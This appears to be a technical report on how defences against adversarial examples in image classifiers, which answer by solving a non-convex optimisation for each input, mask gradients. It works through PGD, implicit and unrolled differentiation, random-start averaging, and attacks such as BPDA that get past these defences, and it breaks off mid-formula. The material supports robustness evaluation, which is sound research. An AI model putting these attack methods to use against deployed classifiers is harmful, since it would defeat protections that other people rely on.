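# Gradient obfuscation in defences that answer by solving a non-convex optimisation problem

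## Defences that solve an optimisation problem for each input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers. An attacker takes a picture that a neural network labels correctly and alters the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network gives the altered picture a different label, often with high confidence. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Another family of defences works when an input arrives. For each input, the system solves an optimisation problem, such as finding the closest image that a generative model can produce, and classifies the solution instead of the input.

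The usual methods for finding adversarial examples follow the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input, and they often fail against defences that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Researchers disagree about whether this failure shows that the defence works or only that the attack was unsuitable.

### What the attacker may do

Let f be a classifier that gives a score to each class, x an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and y its correct label. An attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ such that

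argmaxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ still a valid image.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ fixes how to measure that change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget caps the change to each pixel value. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Under the ℓ₂ norm, the budget caps the Euclidean length of δ, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Neither norm matches human perception very well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to people but a large change in norm. The norm ball does define exactly which inputs are allowed, so others can test claims of robustness.

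A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, but not the random numbers that the defence draws at test time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this assumption, as do most later evaluations. Some evaluators also give the attacker the random numbers, which makes the attacker stronger because the randomised defence becomes deterministic.

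The quantity that everyone would like to know is the worst-case loss,

E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where L measures how wrong the classifier's output is and the average runs over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both attack and training around this expression. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then one minus the worst-case loss is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack.

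Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and use the δ it finds. The loss at that δ cannot exceed the true maximum, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. A better attack may lower the measured accuracy.

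The bound can be very loose. Purification replaces an input with a cleaned version before classification, and diffusion-based purification cleans it with a generative model that removes noise step by step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts how later evaluators challenged the original robustness estimates for this method. One re-evaluation arrived at 45.83%, and another arrived at 16.8%. The second gave the attacker control of the randomness, so the lower figure is not due only to a better search.

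For comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust of them has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at ε = 8/255 and labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. All 98 rely on adversarial training, and their scores come from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to Croce and colleagues, RobustBench excludes models that optimise during inference because a standardised test could not be relied on to measure them accurately. The robust accuracy quoted for an optimising defence therefore tends to be the one its developers measured, until someone attacks the defence again.

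### Projected gradient descent, and what its failure proves

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at x, or at a random point in the norm ball around x, and repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. PGD moves each pixel by a small step α in that direction. If the result has left the ball, the projection Π brings it back to the nearest allowed point. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops, which is quick and usually finds a weaker attack. (The name says descent although the attacker climbs; it is descent on the negative loss.)

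The loss is not concave in x, so PGD can get stuck on a local peak. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball for each of five images per dataset, and let every run continue until the loss levelled off. The peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The experiment is decent evidence for the networks they tested, which had usable gradients, but it does not carry over to a system whose gradients are wrong or missing. In such a system, all 100,000 runs can stall at the same low loss, so their agreement is not evidence that PGD has come close to the highest loss an attacker could reach.

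Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the worst example. Athalye and colleagues stress that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single working attack refutes the defence. If PGD with particular settings returns a harmless image, the ball may still contain an adversarial example that a different search would find.

### The general form and its main variants

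A defence that optimises for each input has the form

z⋆(x) ∈ argmin_z E(z; x), answer = C(z⋆(x)).

The objective E depends on the input x. The defence chooses z, which might be an image, a short code for an image, or a set of network weights, to minimise E, and C turns the chosen z into a label. This report calls the minimisation over z the inner problem, whereas Mądry and colleagues use "inner" for the attacker's maximisation. When E is non-convex in z, it can have many local minima, and the one a descent method reaches depends on where it starts.

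Gould, Hartley and Campbell (2019), in *Deep Declarative Networks*, studied network layers of this form for reasons unrelated to security. They call such a layer declarative because its definition states what the output must satisfy without specifying how to compute it. An attack on such a system is a two-level problem in which the attacker picks δ to maximise the final loss, knowing that the defence will respond by minimising E for the altered input. Gould and colleagues trace problems with this structure back to Stackelberg's work on leader–follower games in the 1930s.

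The best-known variant projects the input onto the range of a generator, a network G that turns a short vector z into an image:

z⋆ = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖₂², answer = f(G(z⋆)).

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) proposed Defense-GAN for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained the generator G only on clean images, so a clean image should lie close to something G can produce. An adversarial perturbation should mostly lie outside G's range, so projecting the input onto that range should remove most of it.

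Purification can also search among images directly. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) look for a nearby image u that solves

x⋆ = argmin over ‖u − x‖₂ ≤ ρ of [ max over ‖η‖₂ ≤ r of R(u + η) ], answer = f(x⋆).

R is the average distance between an image and the results of adding random noise to it and then removing the noise with a trained model. R tends to be low for images that resemble the training data. The maximum over η is meant to avoid sharp, narrow dips in R, which may be errors of the trained model. The noise samples stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Hoang and colleagues chose fixed noise because randomised purification had lost much of its measured robustness once attackers knew the random numbers.

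A different idea is to train one generative model per class and choose the class whose model explains the input best:

answer = argmin_c [ min_z E_c(z; x) ].

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, call their version analysis by synthesis. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, so the system solves ten inner problems per image, one per digit. Each cost E_c combines the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction with a penalty for unlikely codes z.

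Some defences leave the input alone and adjust the network:

w⋆ = argmin_w E(w; x), answer = f(x; w⋆),

where w stands for weights or for the activations inside the network. Croce and colleagues call this model adaptation, as opposed to input purification, in a taxonomy that they drew up in order to re-evaluate nine defences. One of the nine adds an offset to the output of every layer. It finds the offsets by gradient descent, so as to shrink the gap between the activations and a compressed-and-restored copy of them. The ordinary classifier underneath, which has fixed weights and does no optimisation at test time, is the static model.

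Finally, a layer's output can be an equilibrium:

z⋆ = g(z⋆; x), answer = C(z⋆).

If a network applies the same layer g repeatedly, with x as an extra input each time, and its values settle, they settle at a point that g leaves unchanged. A deep equilibrium model solves for that point directly with a root-finding routine. It fits the general form with E(z; x) = ‖g(z; x) − z‖², which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Such models were not invented as defences. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) cites findings that plain ones are vulnerable to attack, despite the hope that an equilibrium, which nearby states flow towards, would also be stable when x changes a little. The paper adds adversarial training to make them robust.

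### The exact minimiser and what the solver returns

The formulas above describe z⋆, the exact minimiser. A running system instead returns ẑ(x), the output of a solver with a particular set of starting points, number of steps and restarts. Samangouei and colleagues call their inner problem "highly non-convex" and approximate its solution by running L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting points. Schott and colleagues evaluate 8,000 random codes per class and run 50 steps of descent from the best. For general equilibrium models, there is no guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that the solver converges to it. Yang and colleagues found that after adversarial training their models needed more solver steps to reach an equilibrium, and that some no longer had a proper fixed point.

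Schott and colleagues derive, for each image, a perturbation size below which the label provably cannot change. The derivation uses the distance from the image to the nearest image that each wrong class's model can produce, and assumes that the solver finds the global minimum. If the solver stops short of that minimum, the computed distance is too large, and so is the guaranteed perturbation size. Schott and colleagues argue that their estimate is very tight in practice, because the space of codes is smooth and has few dimensions, and the 8,000 samples cover it by brute force. That is plausible for digits, but it was observed with one solver on one dataset and is not part of the proof.

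Because of this gap, an input that would fool C(z⋆(x)) may not fool C(ẑ(x)), as attackers found with Defense-GAN, and the reverse can also happen. A white-box attacker faces ẑ, which is an ordinary computer program, so a robustness claim has to specify which of the two functions it concerns.

### Passing on the minimiser, or comparing optimal values

Defense-GAN hands its minimiser to a classifier. Analysis by synthesis throws the minimiser away and compares only how low each cost went. For someone trying to compute a gradient the two are quite different. Let V(x) = E(z⋆(x); x) be the optimal value. By the chain rule,

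dV/dx = ∂E/∂x + (∂E/∂z)(dz⋆/dx) = ∂E/∂x,

because ∂E/∂z is zero at an unconstrained minimum. Gould and colleagues note that in such cases there is no need to send gradients back through the inner problem at all. With E = ‖G(z) − x‖₂², the gradient is simply 2(x − G(z⋆)), so the attacker lowers the cost by moving the image towards its reconstruction. A system that passes z⋆ on to a further classifier offers no such shortcut, and the attacker needs dz⋆/dx, the rate at which the solution itself moves.

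The optimal value is also more stable than the point that attains it. If x moves by δ, its distance to the generator's range changes by at most ‖δ‖₂, however complicated the range is. The nearest point in the range, however, can jump a long way, as it does when x crosses the midline between two candidates. Schott and colleagues rely on the stability of the distance for their guarantee. They also used the structure to attack their own system, with an attack that repeatedly moves the image one per cent of the way towards its reconstruction under the likeliest wrong class. This is essentially the direction that the formula gives. They criticised the projecting defences for leaving the classifier behind the projection as vulnerable as before.

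### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs whenever a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. It can arise by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, whether or not the designer intended it, and named three kinds.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or incorrect. Rounding pixel values can cause them because a small change in the input usually does not change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients, and so can a differentiable operation if following its gradient does not raise the loss over more than a very small distance.

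Stochastic gradients arise when the defence is randomised. An attacker computes the gradient for one random draw, but the attack runs against the next draw, for which that gradient may be a poor guide.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation in which each result is the input to the next. When the chain is a loop, unrolling it (treating its steps as the layers of one network) gives an extremely deep network. The chain rule then multiplies many factors together, and the product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

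Athalye and colleagues classified Defense-GAN as a case of vanishing and exploding gradients, but a defence that solves an optimisation problem for each input can show every kind of gradient obfuscation at once. Its solver may include a non-differentiable projection step, random starting points, and hundreds of iterations. Equilibrium models usually get their gradient from a separate calculation at the solver's final state, which ignores the path the solver took. When Yang and colleagues ran off-the-shelf PGD on these models, the solver's intermediate states looked more robust than its final state in every configuration they tried. They interpreted this as gradient obfuscation because the attack had no access to the intermediate states.

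Sometimes memory is the only obstacle to computing exact gradients. Backpropagating exactly through a long purification run requires storing or recomputing every intermediate step, so evaluators have often used approximate gradients instead. Du and Hill (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, recompute the steps to get exact gradients, and their attacks succeed where attacks using approximate gradients had failed. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a purification defence, cites several studies in which AutoAttack, a standard evaluation tool, overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences because of obfuscated gradients.

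None of these definitions settles whether adversarial examples exist inside the ball, and there are three views on that point. Athalye and colleagues hold that blocked gradients are not robustness, because a better-built attack can still find the examples, and that artificially limiting the attacker's computing power is not meaningful. Samangouei and colleagues hold that the optimisation itself removes the perturbation, so an attack fails because little of the perturbation reaches the classifier. The third view follows cryptography, where, as Mądry and colleagues note, the standard attacker has only limited computing time. It counts a defence as robust if finding an adversarial example takes more computation than any realistic attacker could perform.

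## Why gradient attacks fail when the answer is a non-convex minimiser

When a defence passes its minimiser z⋆(x) to a classifier, a gradient-based attacker needs dz⋆/dx. There is usually no formula for z⋆ to differentiate, only a condition that z⋆ satisfies.

### The implicit gradient

At an unconstrained minimum, the slope of E in z is zero:

E_z(z⋆(x); x) = 0,

where a subscript marks a partial derivative. This holds at every x, so the left side does not change with x, and differentiating it gives

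E_zz · dz⋆/dx + E_zx = 0, and therefore dz⋆/dx = −(E_zz)⁻¹ E_zx.

This formula is the implicit gradient. The Hessian E_zz is the matrix of curvatures in z, and E_zx measures how much the slope in z changes when the input changes. When a change in the input tilts the landscape a little, the minimum moves a long way if the bottom of its well is nearly flat, and only a short way if it is sharply curved. The formula uses only the final point, so the attacker doesn't need to store the solver's steps. In practice, the attacker solves one linear system instead of inverting a matrix.

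The implicit function theorem guarantees the formula if E is twice continuously differentiable near the solution, its gradient in z is zero there, and E_zz is invertible there. The solution then extends to a differentiable function z(x) on some neighbourhood of the input. These conditions don't require z⋆ to be a global minimum of E, or even a local one.

Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*, show this with f(x, y) = xy⁴ + 2x²y³ − 12y². At x = 1 the function has three stationary points in y, at about −3.31, 0 and 1.81, where the implicit differentiation formula gives derivatives of 0.20, 0 and −1.70. The formula applies equally well at 0, which is a local maximum. The two minima move in opposite directions as x grows, so an attacker who differentiates at the wrong one gets a gradient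 with the wrong sign. Gould and colleagues warn that anyone using such gradients must take care to select corresponding solutions from one iteration to the next. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) avoids the issue by assuming that the solution is unique.

The minimiser is unique when the inner problem is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction and at every z. *Amortized Implicit Differentiation for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2021) gives a short proof of this and shows that, because E_zz always has an inverse, z⋆ is a continuously differentiable function of x. The rate at which z⋆ changes with x is at most ‖E_zx‖/μ, so a small perturbation cannot move it far. An attacker therefore has a correct gradient everywhere and faces only the usual difficulty that the final loss is not concave. Constraints can add kinks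 to z⋆. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of minimising y² subject to y ≤ x, whose solution, min(0, x), is continuous but has a corner at zero.

Convexity alone does not guarantee that the minimiser changes continuously with the input. For example, E = xz is convex in z, but its minimiser over z between −1 and 1 jumps from +1 to −1 as x increases through zero. Similar problems arise in bilevel optimisation, which studies one optimisation problem nested in another. According to *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the outer objective may be discontinuous when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) adds that the outer objective may have no stationary points, which leaves a gradient method with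 nothing to converge to. The inner problems of most published defences involve a neural network and are not even convex.

### A landscape with two wells

A two-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand. Let the input be x = (x1, x2), let z be a single number, and let

E(z; x) = ((z − x2)² − 1)²/4 − x1(z − x2), class = sign of z.

E has one well near z = x2 + 1 and another near z = x2 − 1, with a ridge between them. Changing x2 shifts the whole function along z. Changing x1 tilts it, so the right-hand well is deeper when x1 is positive and the left-hand well is deeper when x1 is negative.

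The clean input is (0.2, 0), and the attacker may move it by at most 0.3 in the ℓ₂ norm. The exact minimiser there is z ≈ 1.09, so the class is positive, and the attacker wants to make z negative. Write u = z − x2. Then E_zz = 3u² − 1, and the implicit gradient is

dz⋆/dx = ( 1/(3u² − 1), 1 ),

which is about (0.39, 1) at the clean input. Sliding the landscape looks two and a half times as effective as tilting it, and PGD spends most of its budget accordingly. (For an ℓ₂ budget, PGD steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign.) It settles near (0.08, −0.27), where z ≈ 0.76, and the attack fails. More iterations or smaller steps would not help. That point really is the lowest z that the right-hand well can reach within the budget.

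The perturbation (−0.25, 0) succeeds because it moves the input to (−0.05, 0), where the landscape tilts the other way and the exact minimiser is z ≈ −1.02. Every allowed input with x1 below 0 gets the wrong label, and these inputs form a cap on the left side of the ball with about 11% of its area. If an attacker made ten random guesses, the chance that at least one would land in the cap is about two in three. Random guessing works here because the dimension is low. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in a ball of that dimension a cap that begins at the same two-thirds of the radius holds less than one part in 10³⁹⁰ of the volume. An attacker on a real image therefore needs a direction to search in, and here the gradient gives the wrong one.

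### Jumps between wells

When x1 drops below 0, the exact minimiser jumps from the right-hand well to the left-hand one. On either side of x1 = 0, the implicit gradient exists and is correct, but it describes only how the current well moves and does not depend on the depth of the other well.

Such a jump requires a tie for the minimum. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, recall a version of Berge's maximum theorem: if E is continuous and z ranges over a closed, bounded set, then as x approaches some input, any limit of the minimisers is a minimiser at that input. The exact minimiser therefore cannot jump at an input where it is unique. Two wells tie when their depths are equal, which is a single equation in x, so the ties usually form a surface that has no volume but still divides the input space into regions. PGD evaluates gradients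 at a few hundred points and will practically never land on this surface.

Building a smooth E from smooth networks does not limit how wild the jumps can be. Bolte and colleagues prove that the loss at the minimiser of an infinitely differentiable inner problem can reproduce any lower semicontinuous function whose domain is closed. (A lower semicontinuous function may jump, provided that its value at the jump is not above the values it approaches nearby.) The theorem describes the worst case and does not show that projecting onto a particular image generator is anything like this bad. However, it does mean that we cannot infer that a defence is smooth from the smoothness of its components.

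### Where a well disappears

As x1 decreases, the exact minimiser leaves the right-hand well at x1 = 0, but the well remains until x1 ≈ −0.385. The bottom of the well then meets the ridge at u = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, and both disappear. The curvature 3u² − 1 is zero there, so the inverse curvature in the implicit gradient diverges.

Jiang and colleagues analyse the same event, a saddle-node bifurcation, in a problem that reduces to minimising y³/3 − xy over y. For positive x, this function has a local minimum at y = √x with curvature 2√x, so the implicit gradient is 1/(2√x), which equals 5 at x = 0.01 and 50 at x = 0.0001. At x = 0 the minimum meets a local maximum, and for negative x neither exists. The linear system solved to compute the implicit gradient is ill-conditioned throughout a neighbourhood of the bifurcation, so numerical error can dominate the computed gradient there.

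A well can also vanish without any earlier change in the gradient. In another of their examples, the objective is y1²/2 − 2y2² + xy2, with y2 restricted to between 0 and 1. For positive x, the point (0, 0) is a local minimum because the objective slopes upward in y2 there and y2 cannot go below 0. The minimum stays at (0, 0) as x falls towards 0, so its derivative with respect to x remains zero. At x = 0 the slope is zero and the point becomes a saddle, from which a descent method moves to y2 = 1. Image defences have constraints of this type, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

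Jiang and colleagues show that after an arbitrarily small random change to the inner objective and its constraints, the conditions for differentiating the solution hold at almost every x, with probability one. They also show that for some problems no small change can make the conditions hold at every x. They argue that if a strong enough form of the conditions held everywhere, every input would have the same number of local minima. The two-well landscape has two minima when x1 lies between −0.385 and 0.385 and only one outside that range, so the conditions must fail somewhere as x1 moves out of the range. A small enough smooth change to E can move the point of failure but not remove it.

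An attacker can therefore expect a valid implicit gradient at nearly every input, which is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds.

### The solver's starting point

With small enough steps, gradient descent runs downhill from its starting point and stops at the first local minimum it reaches, even if another is lower. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, call the rule that assigns a stationary point to each input and starting point a selection map. They prove that the selection is differentiable near local minima if changing x does not change the type of any stationary point. This covers some cases in which E_zz has no inverse, such as a valley with a flat floor. If a change in x turns part of the floor into a saddle, the descent moves off along the valley, and the selection jumps.

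In the two-well example, a solver that always starts at z = 1 is robust at this input because its search is incomplete, even though the exact minimiser described by the system's formula is not. At the perturbation (−0.05, 0), which fools the exact minimiser, the solver returns z ≈ 0.97, so the label stays positive. This value is the bottom of the right-hand well, which still exists but is no longer the deepest. No allowed perturbation fools the solver, because the ball reaches only to x1 = −0.1 and the well lasts until x1 = −0.385.

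If the exact minimiser gives the right label, the fixed start that provides this robustness also mislabels every unperturbed input with x2 = 0 and x1 between −0.385 and 0. A defender could fix this by running the solver from both z = 1 and z = −1 and keeping the result with the lower energy. In this example, the repaired solver finds the exact minimiser, which corrects the labels but also brings back the adversarial examples.

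The fixed start does not make PGD reliable either. With a budget of 0.6 the ball extends past x1 = −0.385, so adversarial examples exist for this solver too, provided it takes enough steps to leave the place where the well used to be. PGD from the clean input again mainly shifts the landscape, and it stops near (−0.11, −0.51) with z ≈ 0.43. PGD therefore fails at budgets of both 0.3 and 0.6, and the two runs look alike to the attacker, even though adversarial examples exist only at 0.6.

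When the inner problem is non-convex, the choice of local minimum is part of the defence's definition. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) describes the set of global minimisers as generally unattainable and presents the question of which local minima to treat as representative as unsettled. In a deployed defence, the solver's code determines which minimum is used, usually without anyone having chosen it deliberately.

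### Unrolling the solver

An attacker who wants the derivative of what the solver actually returns can differentiate its steps. Gradient descent with step size η computes

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η E_z(zₜ; x),

and differentiating both sides gives

dzₜ₊₁/dx = (I − η E_zz) · dzₜ/dx − η E_zx,

with both second derivatives taken at zₜ. Unrolling applies this rule through all the steps, so the effect of an early step on the final answer is multiplied by a factor (I − η E_zz) for every later step. Inside a well with a suitable η, each factor shrinks what it multiplies. The contributions then add up like a geometric series, and their sum tends to the implicit gradient of that well. In a direction where the curvature is −c, the factor is 1 + ηc, which is greater than one, and the product grows exponentially for as long as the solver stays in that region.

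In the two-well example, the ridge at the clean input lies at z ≈ −0.21. With η = 0.1 and a start 0.001 to the right of the ridge, the solver moves less than 0.1 in 50 steps, but dz/dx1 is already above 70. The derivative climbs to several hundred before the solver drops into the well, then shrinks to the implicit value of 0.39. If the solver runs for a fixed number of steps and stops before it settles in the well, the attacker gets the large derivative.

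These large derivatives are correct. *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) treats the result of k steps of gradient descent on a smooth inner objective as a function of the input x. For every fixed k, this function is continuously differentiable, even where the exact minimiser jumps. If two nearby inputs send the solver into different wells, the function can't jump between the two answers, so it must change very steeply, and the gradient explodes. The steep part covers a tiny range of inputs, and outside it the unrolled gradient again describes only the current well.

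Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same exploding products in several systems, one of which resembles an inner problem. They placed disks of two sizes in a box at random, ran an optimiser to reach a nearby energy minimum, and differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. When the disks started close to a stable packing, small changes led to the same final packing and the gradients were usable, but from random starts, small changes led to quite different packings. The energy averaged over starts still varied smoothly with the diameter, but individual gradients varied widely, and more so with more optimisation steps.

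In another experiment, Metz and colleagues differentiated through the training of a small network on MNIST with respect to the settings of a learned optimiser. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps at some settings, but only modestly at others. They report that many random directions gave flat, well-behaved losses, and that they picked the plotted one from ten candidates to show the instability. So unrolling can make gradients explode, but not for every solver at every input.

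Unrolled gradients can be poor even when the inner problem is strongly convex. Scieur and colleagues named the effect in *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022), which covers quadratic objectives, and Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis to other smooth problems. Suppose that each solver step shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor ρ < 1, and let e₀ be the initial distance. After k steps, the error of the unrolled derivative is at most

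ρᵏ · (initial derivative error) + k ρᵏ⁻¹ Γ e₀,

where Γ depends on how fast the solver's own derivatives change. The factor k in the second term makes it rise before it falls. With ρ = 0.99 it peaks at about step 100, so a solver that stops there may have a decent answer and a bad derivative. Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the derivative, since those are taken far from the solution and contribute most of the error. This also reduces memory use. It does nothing about jumps, because the remaining steps all lie in the well that the solver has already entered.

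Exact backpropagation also needs more memory as the number of restarts grows. Forward-mode differentiation avoids this by computing the derivative as the solver runs, without storing any history. However, each pass handles only one input direction, so the full gradient for an image takes thousands of passes.

Defenders have cited these difficulties as reasons to trust their defences. PixelDefend, a purification defence, uses a pixel-by-pixel generative model to search for a more probable image near the input. Athalye and colleagues report that its developers dismissed attacks on the complete system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required for unrolling.

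### Random starts

Many solvers draw their starting points at random, which makes the answer random too. Suppose the solver in the two-well example starts once, at a point drawn from a standard normal distribution. The table compares this solver with the exact minimiser and the fixed-start solver, assuming descent always reaches the bottom of a well.

| Input | Exact minimiser | Start at z = 1 | Share of random starts that end below 0 |
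|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0), clean | 1.09 | 1.09 | 42% |
| (0.08, −0.27), found by PGD | 0.76 | 0.76 | 36% |
| (−0.05, 0) | −1.02 | 0.97 | 52% |

Classifying from a single random start mislabels the clean input 42% of the time. Surprisingly, the input that PGD found lowers this error rate. It shifts the landscape and its ridge to the left, so fewer starting points lie beyond the ridge.

Averaging the gradient over many draws, as EOT does, does not solve the problem here. At the clean input, the average of the implicit gradients is about (0.55, 1), while the derivative of the average answer is about (1.43, 0.23), which points in a very different direction. They differ because changing x also moves the ridge, and so changes the share of starts that reach each well, whereas each run's gradient is computed with its well held fixed. A step of length 0.3 against the averaged gradient leads to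 about (0.06, −0.26), where the exact minimiser is still positive. A step of the same length against the derivative of the average answer leads to about (−0.10, −0.05), where the minimiser is negative.

An attacker can estimate that derivative without backpropagation, by running the solver at slightly different inputs and comparing the average answers. Metz and colleagues make a related recommendation for chaotic systems. If the loss is averaged over random noise in the parameters, a gradient estimate from loss values alone can have much lower variance than one from exact gradients. Such estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows. This is a real limitation for image attacks, which have to work in thousands of dimensions, but a less serious one than having no useful direction.

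Restarts make the answer more predictable. When the solver runs from ten random starts and keeps the lowest-energy result, it labels the clean input correctly more than 99.9% of the time. At (−0.05, 0) it finds the left-hand well about 99.9% of the time, so the attack that works on the exact minimiser also works on this solver.

### Differentiating the optimal value

Most of these problems do not affect the optimal value V(x) = E(z⋆(x); x). As shown earlier, its gradient is ∂E/∂x with z held at the minimiser, a result known as the envelope theorem. Danskin's theorem extends this to ties, where several minimisers have the same energy. The rate of change of V in a direction d is then the smallest value of ∂E/∂x · d among those minimisers. Where the minimiser jumps at a tie, V has a kink with a finite gradient on each side.

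A variant of the two-well example shows how much this matters to an attacker. Let V_L and V_R be the energies at the bottom of the left and right wells, and let the defence answer "positive" if V_L − V_R > 0. For every input within the budget, this gives the same label as the sign of the exact minimiser, so the adversarial examples are the same. The gradient of V_L − V_R at the clean input is about (1.97, 0). It points along x1 because sliding the landscape changes neither energy. The difference is about 0.398, so a linear estimate puts the boundary at a distance of 0.398/1.97 ≈ 0.202, close to the true distance of 0.2. A single gradient step of length 0.3 lands at (−0.1, 0) and succeeds.

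So two defences that assign the same labels can respond completely differently to PGD. A defence that classifies by comparing optimal costs, such as analysis by synthesis, is easier to attack because the comparison includes the depth of the losing well, which the implicit gradient leaves out.

Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, analyse the gradient error when the solver stops early. Plugging the approximate minimiser into ∂E/∂x gives an error at most proportional to its distance from the true one. In well-behaved problems, the implicit gradient or unrolling reduces this to roughly the square of the distance, so even a rough solution yields an accurate gradient. Ablin and colleagues then replace E in the outer problem with a different loss, as happens when a classifier acts on the minimiser. Because that loss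 is not flat in z at z⋆, holding z fixed estimates the wrong quantity, however good the solver is, and the errors of the implicit gradient and unrolling no longer shrink with the square of the distance.

Their guarantees assume a unique minimiser. If the solver converges to a local minimum that is not global, ∂E/∂x is the gradient of the energy at that local minimum, not of V. An attacker facing a defence that compares values must still search for the global minimum of each class, but each search that finds one gives a usable gradient.

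### A recorded parallel: the nearest-neighbour detector

Athalye and colleagues met a related failure in a detector of adversarial examples that solves no continuous inner problem. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a score computed from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours in a small batch of clean examples:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x)/r_k(x) ) )⁻¹,

where rᵢ(x) is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to k. The distances are between activations inside the classifier, one score per layer, and a logistic regression on the scores decides whether the input is adversarial. Ma and colleagues, who proposed the detector, had found that adversarial examples tend to have higher scores than normal images. They did not intend it as a defence, but they did test it with an attack of their own, which added a penalty for high LID to the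 usual objective. It achieved 0% success even though the size of the perturbation was unlimited.

The score is differentiable once the neighbours are fixed. Choosing the neighbours is a small optimisation problem over a finite set, and its solution stays constant until another example becomes closer. The gradient therefore describes how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but the best adversarial example may have entirely different neighbours. Athalye and colleagues give this as the reason the attack failed. The case closely resembles the two-well example, except that the sorted distances change continuously when one neighbour replaces another, so the score has kinks where a minimiser would jump.

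They dropped the LID penalty instead of trying to repair the gradient. They then generated high-confidence adversarial examples, which the classifier gets wrong by a wide margin, without using the detector. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%. The detector classified 97% of these images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images.

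## The view that blocked gradients are not robustness

Athalye and colleagues defeated the LID detector without getting a useful gradient from it. This is consistent with their view that robustness depends on which inputs exist within the perturbation budget. They ask defenders to make specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Such a claim covers every input within the budget and specifies what the attacker knows, but it leaves the choice of attack open. If any allowed perturbation of an image fools the system, the system is not robust at that image, however hard the perturbation is to find.

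By the same reasoning, a defence is not more robust just because attacking it is slow. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand iterations. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, and an attack takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, they hold that the second is no more robust. This is an easy case, since any attacker can wait ten seconds. It does not address those who count an attack's computational difficulty as robustness, because they appeal to hardness results about computations that no attacker could ever complete.

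This argument settles what robustness means, but showing that a particular defence lacks it still requires producing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues therefore developed methods for overcoming each kind of obfuscated gradient and tested them on published defences.

### BPDA: a substitute for the missing derivative

Suppose a defence turns the input x into a cleaned image g(x) and passes that to an ordinary classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker wants is

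J_gᵀ ∇L(g(x)),

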